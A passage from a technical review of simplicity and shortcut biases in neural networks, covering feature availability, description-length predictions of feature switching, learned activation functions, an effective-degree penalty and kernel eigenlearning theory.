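Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The sign of each hidden number predicts the label with a chosen accuracy. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without making it more predictive.

The two features were correlated, so even an ideal classifier would rely somewhat on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues measured a network's bias as how much more it relied on the shortcut than the ideal classifier did. When both features were 90% accurate, networks preferred the one with the larger amplitude. Networks were also biased when the shortcut was only 85% accurate but had 64 times the amplitude, and this bias grew with depth. Linear networks were nearly unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias, which is one reason to look for a remedy in the activation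 function.

For very wide two-layer ReLU networks, they derived the exchange rate between the two quantities. Let $\mu$ be the distance of each class's average from zero, in standard deviations of the feature. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut when

$$\alpha_s \mu_s > \alpha_c \mu_c$$

Accuracies of 90% and 85% correspond to $\mu = 1.28$ and $\mu = 1.04$, so the less accurate feature needs an amplitude only 1.24 times as large to be favored. Because the derivation relies on several approximations and the difference between the features appears only in a ninth derivative, it gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

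The area a feature covers in an image has a similar effect. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. A ResNet-18 relied more on a larger circle's colour than on the square's, even when the square's was more predictive. On Waterbirds photographs, networks relied on the background more than an ideal classifier would. Shrinking the background or removing its colour helped them recognise birds in the wrong surroundings.

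A feature's availability matches the size of the weights it needs more closely than the length of its description. A feature with 64 times the amplitude needs only 1/64 of the weight to have the same effect on the output. But a program that reads the colour of a large circle is no shorter than one that reads the colour of a small circle, so availability is not the same as a short description.

The make-up of the training data matters too. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed a linear network trained with squared error on data that form several clusters. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

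$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \|\mu_k\|}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k \|\mu_k\|^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\sigma^2$ the variance within clusters. With centres at distance 1 and a variance of 0.5, a cluster with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.64 and one with 10% gets 0.17. If the variance is close to zero, both weights are close to 1. This weight is the best possible one for the training loss, however. The imbalance therefore comes from what the loss rewards, not from an inductive bias.

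Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour cues and found that networks' reliance on them differed greatly between real domains. Networks for everyday photographs depended mostly on local shape, although many researchers had believed that convolutional networks inherently classify by texture. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for remote sensing more on texture. This does not prove that the cues' availability changed, because their predictivity also differs between domains.

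### Description length as a predictor

Hermann's account needs a separate scale for availability, and it is unclear how to compare amplitude with, for example, depth of processing. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues express both sides of the trade-off in bits. Abudy and colleagues had added a description-length penalty to the training loss, whereas Marty and colleagues ask whether ordinary training, without this penalty, already behaves as though it minimised description length.

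As in two-part MDL, the learner pays $L(p)$ bits for a model $p$ and then pays for the $N$ labels given that model. Some uncertainty in the labels is unavoidable, and it costs the same number of bits whichever model the learner chooses. What differs is the excess cost per label, $D(p)$, the average number of extra bits that the learner pays because $p$ is not the true distribution of labels. (Statisticians know it as the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to $p$.) The learner should therefore choose

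$$\hat{p}_N = \arg\min_p \left[ L(p) + N \cdot D(p) \right]$$

As with the earlier 20-bit and 500-bit rules, a more complex model $p_2$ with a lower excess cost overtakes a simpler one $p_1$ once there are enough examples. The switch comes at

$$N^* = \frac{L(p_2) - L(p_1)}{D(p_1) - D(p_2)}$$

This example compares three candidate models. A shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess of 0.25 bits per label. A reliable feature takes 1,100 bits and has an excess of 0.05 bits per label. An environment-specific model takes 6,100 bits and has no excess, because it identifies the source of each example (such as the hospital that produced a scan) and applies the rule that holds there. The total lengths in bits are as follows.

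| Training examples | Shortcut | Reliable feature | Environment-specific model | Shortest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 350 | 1,150 | 6,100 | Shortcut |
| 5,000 | 1,350 | 1,350 | 6,100 | Tie |
| 20,000 | 5,100 | 2,100 | 6,100 | Reliable feature |
| 100,000 | 25,100 | 6,100 | 6,100 | Tie |
| 500,000 | 125,100 | 26,100 | 6,100 | Environment-specific model |

The learner prefers the reliable feature only between 5,000 and 100,000 examples. Reaching the lower threshold makes it more robust, because the shortcut's errors then outweigh its simplicity. Past the upper threshold it becomes less robust, because it switches to the environment-specific model, which does better on the training distribution but can fail in a new hospital. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data can therefore act as regularisation. This advice applies only when the reliable feature predicts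 the training data less well than the environment-specific model, since otherwise the learner would never switch.

Real photographs probably contain cues of this kind. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) reports that general-purpose vision models can detect traces of the camera that took a picture. These traces can help a model classify images whenever different cameras tend to photograph different things.

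The formula can also explain Shah's experiments. A 0 or a 1 on top of the image already determines the label, so using the photograph adds complexity without improving the fit, however much data there is. On the 50-coordinate data, the noisy coordinate leaves one label in ten completely undecided, which adds 0.1 bits per label. Networks should therefore switch to the slab rule once the number of examples exceeds ten times the difference in complexity between the two rules, measured in bits. The networks had not switched, so on this account they had too few examples. Nobody measured the complexity of the rules, so this explanation is untested.

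### Measuring the cost of a model

Marty and colleagues estimated $L(p)$ by prequential coding. The learner transmits the labels one at a time to a receiver who already has the inputs, encoding each label with a network trained on the ones before it:

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $p_{i-1}$ is the network after training on the first $i-1$ examples. The receiver knows the training procedure and has already decoded those labels, so it can train the same network and use it to decode the next label. The sender therefore doesn't have to transmit the weights. After decoding the last label, the receiver can train the final network $p_N$ without receiving more data.

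The total therefore pays for the labels and for the model together. To isolate the model, Marty and colleagues subtract what the same labels would have cost with the final network:

$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i) + \log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i) \right]$$

The model's description length is the area between the learning curve and its final level. Suppose the first 100 labels take 1 bit each to encode, the next 100 take 0.5 bits each, and all later ones take 0.1 bits each. The model's description length is then $100 \times 0.9 + 100 \times 0.4 = 130$ bits. If the same network learned the same function five times as fast, it would be 26 bits. In this sense, a simple function is one that the network learns from few examples.

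Blier and Ollivier (2018) showed in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that deep networks compress data very well in this way. They encoded the MNIST labels in 4,100 bits, about 2% of the length needed without a model. It is less certain how many of the total bits are needed to describe the model alone. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same subtraction but calls the result a crude estimate.

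### The coloured-digit experiment

The task in Marty and colleagues' benchmark was to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5. Each image contained three features:

- The shape of the digit determined the label, except that the researchers could flip a fraction of the labels at random.
- The colour depended on the label and on the environment. In one environment, label 0 was green and label 1 was red, and in the other the colours were reversed.
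- A watermark in the last column of pixels revealed the environment. Each environment had its own bank of random 32-bit patterns, so a network had to memorise the patterns to use them.

They tested the two switches separately. In the first experiment, the images had no watermark, and three quarters of them came from one environment. Predicting from colour alone was therefore right 75% of the time and required 0.81 more bits per label than predicting from shape, which was always right. The theory predicts a switch from colour to shape.

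In the second experiment, the environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, which left shape with an excess of 0.61 bits. The colours matched the labels after flipping, so a network that recognised all 100 watermark patterns could combine watermark and colour to get every label right. The theory predicts that the network will switch from the reliable feature to the environment-specific model.

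To evaluate each feature separately, Marty and colleagues shuffled the others so that they carried no information, then trained networks on data sets of increasing size. They measured the loss per label on the original, unshuffled distribution. They also trained networks on the full data, with all features intact, and shuffled one feature at a time in the test images. They identified the feature a network relied on as the one whose shuffling reduced accuracy most. The observed switching point was the number of training examples at which shuffling one feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling another.

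Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Networks abandoned the colour sooner when it was noisier, and switched to the watermark later when the bank of watermark patterns was larger. (According to one caption in the paper, larger banks bring the switch forward, but this looks like a mistake, since the formula puts it later.) The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts that they drop one feature abruptly. Marty and colleagues attribute this difference to their candidate models, which each use a separate set of features, while a real network can mix them.

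The points lay close to the line where the two numbers are equal, which matters more than the correlation, because a correlation would be just as high if every prediction were wrong by the same factor. The evidence is still narrow, since all the networks were small and fully connected, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and were trained from random weights on images of 32 by 32 pixels. Prequential coding requires training a new network for every point on the curve, which would have taken too much compute for anything larger.

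### Is the prediction circular?

The rule "minimise the total description length" is general, but the description lengths it uses come from the network whose behaviour it is supposed to predict. If they were only a restatement of which feature the network preferred, the theory would predict nothing.

Marty and colleagues measured how fast a network learns each feature when it is the only informative one, and used this to predict which feature the network uses when more than one is informative. This is a real prediction, because the networks could have behaved differently when the features competed.

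It is also a more modest prediction than the language of compression suggests. Marty and colleagues let the compressor choose partly trained networks as well as fully trained ones. Let $\ell(n)$ be the loss on new examples of a network that has learned one feature from $n$ examples, and suppose that this loss is the same on the original data. A version that stopped after $t$ examples has a total cost of

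$$\int_0^t \left[\ell(n) - \ell(t)\right] dn + N\,\ell(t)$$

The derivative with respect to $t$ is $(N-t)\,\ell'(t)$. While the loss is falling, this is negative for $t$ below $N$ and positive above it, so the best version is the one that has seen exactly $N$ examples. Its total cost is

$$\int_0^N \ell(n)\, dn$$

The theory therefore predicts a switch when the cumulative losses of the two single-feature learners become equal. Under a simpler rule, the network would use whichever feature gives the lower loss at $N$. The switch would then come earlier, but changes in noise or in the size of the watermark banks would move it in the same direction under both rules. Marty and colleagues do not compare the two rules, so their results support a trade-off between learning speed and accuracy more strongly than they support description length in particular.

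The watermark banks are the least circular part of the experiment because their complexity can be measured without the network. Writing out one pattern for each environment takes 64 bits, and writing out 100 for each takes 6,400, so one could have predicted without training a network that the larger bank would delay the switch. The shape of a handwritten digit has no comparable count, and the number of examples a network needs to learn it depends heavily on the architecture.

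Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, worked out which description length prequential coding measures. They consider the difference between the prequential code length and $\hat{L}$, the cost of the training labels under the final network. If training is deterministic, they prove that on average

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{preq}} - \hat{L}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 T(\theta \mid X)\right]$$

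where $T(\theta \mid X)$ is the probability that this training algorithm ends at the weights $\theta$ on the inputs $X$, when the labels vary as they would in repeated samples. The right-hand side is the length of a code that gives the shortest names to the weights the algorithm reaches most often. So the measured cost is an upper bound on a description length, but the language of the description belongs to the learner. The proof also needs a condition that fails when the network underfits, or when it memorises so strongly that its weights almost reveal the training labels.

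Yang and colleagues also found that across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the difference had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training error. Some of this correlation comes from how the difference is calculated. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* points out that prequential coding evaluates each batch before training on it, so the losses it adds up are already estimates of test loss.

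Marty and colleagues acknowledge that the model cost depends on the learner, and they expect pretraining to lower it. This would change which function a network learns from the same data. Suppose pretraining reduced the cost of the reliable feature in the example from 1,100 bits to 300 and left the other costs unchanged. The network would then switch from the shortcut to the reliable feature at 1,000 examples instead of 5,000. With 3,000 examples, a network trained from random weights would use the shortcut, while a pretrained copy would use the reliable feature. The same formula applies to both networks, but pretraining has changed how the functions rank, as claim (c) requires.

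Language models provide some evidence that this happens. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, used prequential code length to measure how easily a model could extract a feature. They began with a small LSTM that classified sequences of ten numbers. In the initial training data, a spurious feature (the number 2 appears somewhere) always occurred with a target feature that determined the label. They then replaced some of the 200,000 examples with ones that had the spurious feature but not the target. When the target was just as easy to extract (the number 1 appears somewhere), replacing 0.1% of the examples was enough for the network to learn the right rule. When the target was that the first and last numbers were equal, the network still made errors after they replaced a large share.

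The measured code length was 397,640 bits for the second target and 290 for the first. Any set of 200,000 two-way labels can be sent in 200,000 bits, one per label. Lovering and colleagues explain that networks overfitted when they had little data and then made confident mistakes on the next block of labels. The larger figure is a fair sign of how hard the second target was for this LSTM, but it cannot be the length of the shortest description.

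They then fine-tuned several language models on 20 small sets of English sentences, where a grammatical rule competed with a cue such as sentence length. They measured how hard the rule and the cue were for each model to extract. The easier the rule was relative to the cue, the less evidence against the cue the model needed. BERT and T5, which had been pretrained on large amounts of text, did well across the test sentences, while an LSTM with only pretrained word vectors struggled on many of the tasks. Because the models also differ in architecture, this comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining. The coloured digits would suit the cleaner test of claim (c) proposed earlier, because the difficulty of extracting each feature, measured in a fresh and a pretrained copy of the same model, should predict how far apart the copies' switching points lie.

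## Activation functions fitted to each dataset

Pretraining can change which features a network learns easily, but it requires a large amount of other data. Replacing the activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input, is a smaller change. The seven-bit experiments suggested that the activation matters, because simplicity bias depended on the size of the weights in tanh networks but hardly at all in ReLU networks. If ordinary networks get their bias from ReLU, researchers can try another activation function and see which tasks improve.

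### The complexity of untrained networks

Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, measured what random weights compute when the inputs are continuous. Most of their networks read two numbers between −1 and 1 and returned one. They evaluated each network on a regular grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting picture in three ways. The first breaks the function into waves and takes their average frequency, where $\tilde f(k)$ is the size of the wave with frequency $k$:

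$$C_{\text{Fourier}}(f) = \frac{\sum_k k\,\tilde f(k)}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)}$$

The second measure takes the same average but uses polynomials of increasing degree instead of waves. The third is a Lempel-Ziv count like the one in the Boolean experiments.

Virtually all random ReLU networks had low complexity, even with six layers and weights ten times their usual size. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by ten multiplies its output by ten without changing the curve's shape, whereas it makes a tanh curve ten times as steep. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer to a standard mean and spread, also kept complexity low by removing the effect of weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, held complexity near its lowest level at any depth. Multiplying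 internal signals together, as transformers do in their attention layers, raised complexity. Changing the width of the network had no effect.

Teney and colleagues conclude that every architecture has a characteristic complexity, which need not be low. To show that it can be high, they built a network that gives equal weight to every frequency. When its parameters are random, the network computes functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it had no practical use. A simplicity bias is therefore a property of certain designs, which researchers arrived at largely by trial and error. Claim (a) can then hold only within a single architecture.

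The supplement to *Neural Redshift* states the link to generalisation formally. Let $F$ be the target function and $c_1$ and $c_2$ the characteristic complexities of two architectures, and let $g$ be the monotonic function that converts untrained complexity into trained complexity. If

$$|C(F) - g(c_1)| < |C(F) - g(c_2)|$$

then the first architecture should generalise better. Since $g$ is unknown, the rule cannot pick the best architecture for a task in advance. It does predict that more complex targets need architectures with a higher characteristic complexity.

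Teney and colleagues tested this prediction on a task in which the network adds several integers and decides whether the sum falls in the lower half of a cycle of length $M$. The answer alternates faster when the cycle is shorter. A ReLU network generalised only for $M=10$, although it also fit the training data perfectly for $M=7$ and $M=4$. They then trained networks with other activations and multiplied each unit's input by a constant $\alpha$, which raises the characteristic complexity. Some of these networks learned all three versions, and with the bell-shaped activation the best $\alpha$ grew as the cycle got shorter. But some activations failed at every $\alpha$. The formal rule is therefore too strong, because a single number for complexity leaves out part of what makes an architecture suit a task.

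The trained function's simplicity does not seem to come from the random starting function. When Teney and colleagues took an architecture biased towards simple functions and started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex one, the trained function was not complex.

### Learning the curve from data

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney and colleagues let each dataset determine the activation function. They represented the curve by about 50 points, evenly spaced between inputs of −5 and 5 and joined by straight lines. The heights of the points are free, so the curve can be smooth, jagged or periodic. The search repeats these steps:

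1. Draw fresh random weights and a new split of the data into training and validation examples.
2. Train the weights on the training examples, keeping the curve fixed.
3. Adjust the heights of the points to reduce the loss on the validation examples.

They then freeze the curve and train new networks with it in the ordinary way. The fresh weights and data splits keep the curve from overfitting to one network.

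To measure the complexity of a trained network, they follow its output $f$ along straight lines between pairs of training examples and add up all the rises and falls. This is the total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV}(f) = \underset{x_1,\,x_2}{\mathrm{average}} \int_{x_1}^{x_2} |f'(x)|\,dx$$

Before adding, they subtract the straight line joining the two end values, so a linear function scores zero. The scores correlate closely with the Fourier measure but are comparable only within one dataset.

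On image classification, the search found almost nothing better than ReLU. It used fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and the learned curves brought slight gains on SVHN and CIFAR-10. When the search started from ReLU, it found a smooth variant very similar to GELU, which many current networks use. When it started from a flat line, it found wave-like curves that did about as well as ReLU, so ReLU is close to one good solution but there are others.

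The result changed when the same images became a regression task, in which the network predicts the class number as a single value that is rounded to the nearest class. Test accuracies for networks with four hidden layers, in per cent, were as follows.

| Activation | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 76.7 | 73.9 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
| Learned on MNIST | 79.7 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 18.2 |
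| Learned on Fashion-MNIST | 64.3 | 75.1 | 39.7 | 23.7 |
| Learned on SVHN | 61.0 | 73.2 | 54.1 | 19.2 |
| Learned on CIFAR-10 | 57.6 | 74.5 | 41.0 | 22.6 |
| Learned on all four | 76.2 | 72.8 | 45.0 | 17.4 |

An activation function learned on the same dataset beat ReLU every time, by between 1.2 and 11.2 points. In regression, but not in classification, the more accurate networks also had higher total variation. These regression tasks are rather artificial, because the numbering of clothes or animals is arbitrary. Similar pictures can have distant targets, so the function has to jump between them. Predicting a quantity such as temperature might not require such jumps.

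Teney and colleagues also used less artificial data, 16 tabular classification datasets on which ordinary ReLU networks were generally less accurate than boosted decision trees (large collections of small trees of yes-or-no questions). Learned activations closed the gap, as did $\tanh(\alpha x)$ with only $\alpha$ tuned. Learning a separate activation for each input column gave the best results and sometimes beat the trees. These networks changed their output sharply at particular values of single columns, much as a tree does. The best level of complexity differed between datasets, and on some the simplest functions were best and ReLU did quite well.

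The shortcut-learning experiments used digit-and-photograph images like those of Shah and colleagues, but with all ten classes of each. A ReLU network relied on the digit alone and did no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. With an activation function learned for the photographs, the network relied more on them, but its accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on images where only the photograph predicted the label. With enough further training, it came to rely mainly on the digit anyway.

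The largest gains were on the small algorithmic problems used to study grokking. On addition modulo 27, the learned activation looked like a sine wave, and networks that used it converged about ten times as fast as ReLU networks, which essentially removed the delay before generalisation. Across 22 such problems, one shared activation reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. Some networks with learned activations lost test accuracy as training continued, and Teney and colleagues have no explanation for this. ReLU networks did not lose test accuracy once they had generalised.

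### How much does the curve know about the task?

A fitted activation already contains information from its dataset, so comparing it with ReLU does not quite compare two general-purpose biases. Teney and colleagues accept that learned activations carry more information than ordinary architectural choices. The problem is worst in the shortcut experiment. The validation images there combined an informative photograph with a random digit, which reveals exactly which feature the search should favour, and anyone who had such images could train on them instead.

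The other results are less vulnerable. On tabular data, tuning one number was enough to close the gap with tree-based models, and practitioners routinely tune several numbers per dataset. In a check on Fashion-MNIST regression with a smaller network, ReLU reached 53.1% and a learned activation function reached 57.2%. An activation function chosen only to reduce the training loss reached 56.7%, so the held-out labels contributed little of the gain.

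Transfer between tasks gives a better idea of what the curves have learned. On the algorithmic problems, an activation learned on a single task averaged 54.0% across all 22, so most of what it had learned applied to the whole family. On the image regression tasks, by contrast, a curve learned on one dataset and used on another did worse than ReLU in eight of the table's twelve cases. The CIFAR-10 curve cut accuracy on MNIST by 19 points. Three of the four improvements were on CIFAR-10, where ReLU was barely better than guessing, although Teney and colleagues describe these results as positive transfer.

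One way around the objection is to choose the activation on unrelated data. Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic score decides which ones survive. The score was the error on simple synthetic functions outside the range of inputs used in training. Several of the successful activations added a periodic part to a standard curve, for example

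$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) + 0.1\sin x$$

This activation had a loss of 0.055 on the synthetic test data, compared with 0.079 for GELU and 0.093 for ReLU. It also beat ReLU overall on four benchmarks covering images, molecules and the execution of algorithms. The activation with the lowest synthetic loss, 0.030, did not generalise well to any of the new datasets. Vitvitskyi and colleagues found that the more elaborate candidates exploited statistics of the synthetic data. A small departure from the usual bias can therefore help on tasks that were not used to choose it, but a search that runs too long overfits the tasks used in it.

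ReLU's failures support claim (b), since its fixed ranking suits some tasks and not others. The search and training together form a learner whose ranking changes with the data, as in claim (c), but only because Teney and colleagues built it to do so.

### Smooth functions and short programs

Total variation and frequency measure how much a function wiggles, which is different from the length of the program needed to compute it. For example, the total variation of $\sin(2\pi kx)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1 is $4k$, because its value rises and falls by a total of 4 in each cycle. Specifying $k$ takes about $\log_2 k$ bits. Raising $k$ from 1 to 1,000 increases the total variation from 4 to 4,000 but lengthens the program by about ten bits.

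Modular addition, like parity, can be computed by a short program, but its output jumps repeatedly. ReLU networks' difficulty with it is therefore evidence of a bias towards smooth functions, and does not show whether a bias towards short programs would be useful. The best activation for modular addition, a sine wave, also has a short description. The tabular results are harder to classify, because a rule with a sharp threshold, such as one that treats Sundays differently, can be very short, and nobody measured how long a program those datasets need.

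Teney and colleagues found that compressibility correlated closely with frequency and polynomial degree across their random networks. Periodic functions can be exceptions, as parity was.

### One penalty for many tasks

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, take the opposite approach and look for one measure of simplicity that helps everywhere. Like total variation, their measure follows a network's output along straight lines between pairs of examples. A number $t$ runs from 0 at one example to 1 at the other, and a polynomial approximates the output at each point:

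$$P(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} c_k\,T_k(2t-1), \qquad \mathrm{ED}(P) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} k\,|c_k|$$

$T_k$ is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree $k$, from a standard family that keeps the fit numerically stable. The effective degree (ED) weights each component by its degree. An output of $0.7\,T_1$, a straight line, has an effective degree of 0.7, while $0.5\,T_1 + 0.2\,T_3$ has an effective degree of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.1$. The network's effective degree is the average over many pairs.

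Among ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of settings, effective degree tracked the gap between training and test accuracy better than the weight norm or sharpness (how fast the loss rises when the weights change). During grokking on division modulo 97, effective degree rose while the network memorised, peaked near the drop in validation loss and then fell, while the weight norm kept rising.

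Because the polynomial fit is differentiable, gradient descent can minimise effective degree directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{ED}$$

In most experiments, Zhang and colleagues fitted a cubic to four points on each line, which roughly doubled the computation needed for training. For classification, they also replaced the network's outputs at the two ends of each line with the true labels. The results below are percentage accuracies, except for CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, which is scored by a correlation multiplied by 100.

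| Task and network | Without penalty | With penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformer | 87.80 | 90.82 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer, original recipe | 71.37 | 72.76 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer, stronger recipe | 74.42 | 75.01 |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 81.35 | 82.19 |
| Same CLIP model, average of five shifted test sets | 53.69 | 55.29 |
| BERT, textual entailment (RTE) | 70.28 | 71.12 |
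| BERT, paraphrase detection (MRPC) | 86.74 | 87.66 |
| BERT, grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 62.31 | 62.45 |

The image gains are solid, and the improvement on shifted test sets is encouraging because a simplicity penalty could easily have increased reliance on shortcuts. The text gains are smaller than, or about the same size as, the variation between random seeds. Agents trained on four video games from the Procgen benchmark did better on unseen levels or learned faster.

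This is good evidence that one formula can help on several kinds of task, but weaker evidence for a global complexity penalty, partly because effective degree ranks functions only once the inputs are chosen. When Zhang and colleagues computed the penalty along lines between images of random noise, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 87.31%, slightly below the result with no penalty. The measure works only near realistic data, so the same function can be simple for one dataset and complex for another. They also retuned $\lambda$ for each kind of task, from 0.01 on the games to 7 in one CIFAR-10 set-up. The losses have different scales, and $\lambda$ does not change the order of functions that fit equally well, so this retuning is less of a problem for a global penalty than it seems.

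The task-relative argument can also apply within a single agent. In a game-playing agent, Zhang and colleagues penalised the network that chose actions but not the one that estimated future reward. They reasoned that expected reward can change abruptly, for instance at the edge of a cliff, so a smooth estimate might be worse.

The penalty did not help when the simple feature was the wrong one. On two-class images like those of Shah and colleagues, accuracy with randomised digits was 48.05% without the penalty and 47.95% with it.

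Almost all of these gains come from images, text classification and games played from images. Teney and colleagues had found that image classification is the case where the usual bias already fits well, so a smoothness penalty could be expected to be safe there on either account. Zhang and colleagues did not apply the penalty to tabular data or regression. The 16 tabular datasets would better distinguish the two accounts, because accuracy peaked at low complexity on some of them and at high complexity on others. A penalty that suits every task should improve accuracy on both groups, while on the task-relative account the best $\lambda$ for the second group should be close to zero.

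## Kernel regression, where the match between learner and task can be computed

Choosing an activation function for a task takes a search, because nobody knows in advance which ranking of functions each one produces. Kernel regression is an older, simpler method whose ranking researchers can write down. They can then calculate the expected test error from that ranking and the target function.

A kernel $K(x,x')$ scores how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the value at a new input $x$ from its similarity to the $n$ training inputs $x_j$:

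$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\,K(x,x_j)$$

The method chooses the coefficients $a_j$ so that $\hat f$ matches every training label. Adding an optional ridge penalty gives $\hat f$ a smaller norm but leaves some training error.

Very wide neural networks can behave in the same way. When gradient descent takes a small step on the example $x'$, it moves the weights $\theta$ along the gradient of the output at $x'$. The output at another input $x$ then changes in proportion to

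$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

This is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how much training on one input affects the output at another. In most networks, the gradients change as the weights move, so the kernel changes too. In a very wide network with the usual scaling of the starting weights, each weight moves so little that the gradients stay nearly constant, although the many small movements add up to a large change in the output. This is the lazy training discussed in the grokking experiments. In an infinitely wide network, training all the layers amounts to kernel regression with the tangent kernel and no ridge penalty. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) use this correspondence to study such networks in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*.

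### Easy and hard patterns

Each kernel comes with a list of patterns called eigenfunctions. An eigenfunction $\phi_i$ satisfies

$$\int K(x,x')\,\phi_i(x')\,p(x')\,dx' = \lambda_i\,\phi_i(x)$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the inputs. The left-hand side replaces the pattern's value at $x$ with a sum of its values everywhere, weighted by similarity to $x$. An eigenfunction keeps its shape under this smoothing, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the factor by which its size changes. A slow wave has a large eigenvalue because similar inputs have similar values. A fast wave has a small one because its positive and negative values nearly cancel. If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle and similarity depends only on distance, the eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves.

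The eigenfunctions are orthogonal, and any target that the kernel can express is a combination of them, $f = \sum_i v_i\phi_i$. The size that kernel regression tries to keep small is

$$\|f\|_K^2 = \sum_i \frac{v_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Without a ridge penalty, the method returns the function for which this norm is smallest among those that fit the training data. Each unit of $v_i^2$ adds 1 to the squared norm if the pattern's eigenvalue is 1, and 100 if it is 0.01. Kernel regression therefore has a true complexity penalty with a known formula. The eigenfunctions depend on the kernel and on which inputs are common, but not on the labels.

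During training, the learner also fits eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues faster. With plentiful data and small steps, the error along an eigenfunction shrinks like $e^{-\lambda_i t}$ with training time $t$. Reducing it to 1% of its initial value takes 4.6 units of time if $\lambda_i = 1$ and 460 if $\lambda_i = 0.01$. In 2019, Nasim Rahaman and colleagues described this behaviour in ordinary networks as spectral bias, the tendency to learn low frequencies before high ones. Canatar and colleagues derive a second form, in which patterns with large eigenvalues need fewer examples.

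### A fixed supply of learnability

*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) defines a quantity, learnability, that makes the competition between patterns explicit. The learnability of a target $f$ of unit size is the average, over all inputs, of the product of $f$ and the prediction $\hat f$ of a learner trained on $f$. For an eigenfunction, it is 0 if the learner has learned nothing of the pattern and 1 if it has learned the pattern completely.

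With no ridge penalty, the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions add up to exactly $n$, the number of distinct training examples. This holds because the map from target to prediction in kernel regression is a projection. The map is linear, and refitting a prediction's values at the same training inputs returns the same prediction. It projects onto the $n$-dimensional space of functions that the kernel can produce from the training inputs. The learnabilities sum to the trace of this projection, and the trace of a projection equals the dimension of the space it projects onto.

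The conservation law is a sharper version of the no-free-lunch theorem. For the seven-bit tables, the original theorem averages over all $2^{128}$ labellings, most of which are of no interest, whereas the conservation law applies to any 128 orthogonal functions, such as the parities of all the subsets of the seven bits. With 64 examples, the learnabilities of these 128 functions add up to 64, an average of one half, whichever kernel we choose. A kernel that makes some of them easier to learn must make others harder. Learnability is distinct from accuracy but limits it, because the expected squared error on a target with learnability $\mathcal{L}$ is at least $(1-\mathcal{L})^2$.

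The law is exact for kernel regression and approximate for networks. Simon and colleagues checked it on ten points around a circle, using each of the ten eigenfunctions in turn as the target. For wide networks with various depths and activations, the ten learnabilities added up to roughly the number of training points.

It also explains the trouble with parity. On Boolean inputs, the eigenfunctions of a fully connected network's kernel are the subset parities, and a parity's eigenvalue depends only on how many bits it involves. Greg Yang and Hadi Salman proved that among parities of an odd number of bits, those with more bits never have larger eigenvalues. The parity of all $d$ bits, for odd $d$, is therefore the least learnable of $2^{d-1}$ functions that share at most $n$ units, which gives

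$$\text{error} \ge \left(1 - \frac{n}{2^{d-1}}\right)^2$$

Reaching an error of 0.01 takes at least 58 examples for a parity of seven bits and about 944,000 for a parity of 21 bits. A parity of $k$ bits has sensitivity $k$, so ranking parities by the number of examples they need also ranks them by sensitivity. Sensitivity fitted the Boolean experiments better than program length did.

### Calculating the test error

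To find how the supply is divided among the eigenfunctions, Simon and colleagues derived

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa}, \qquad \text{where } \kappa \text{ solves } \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa} = n$$

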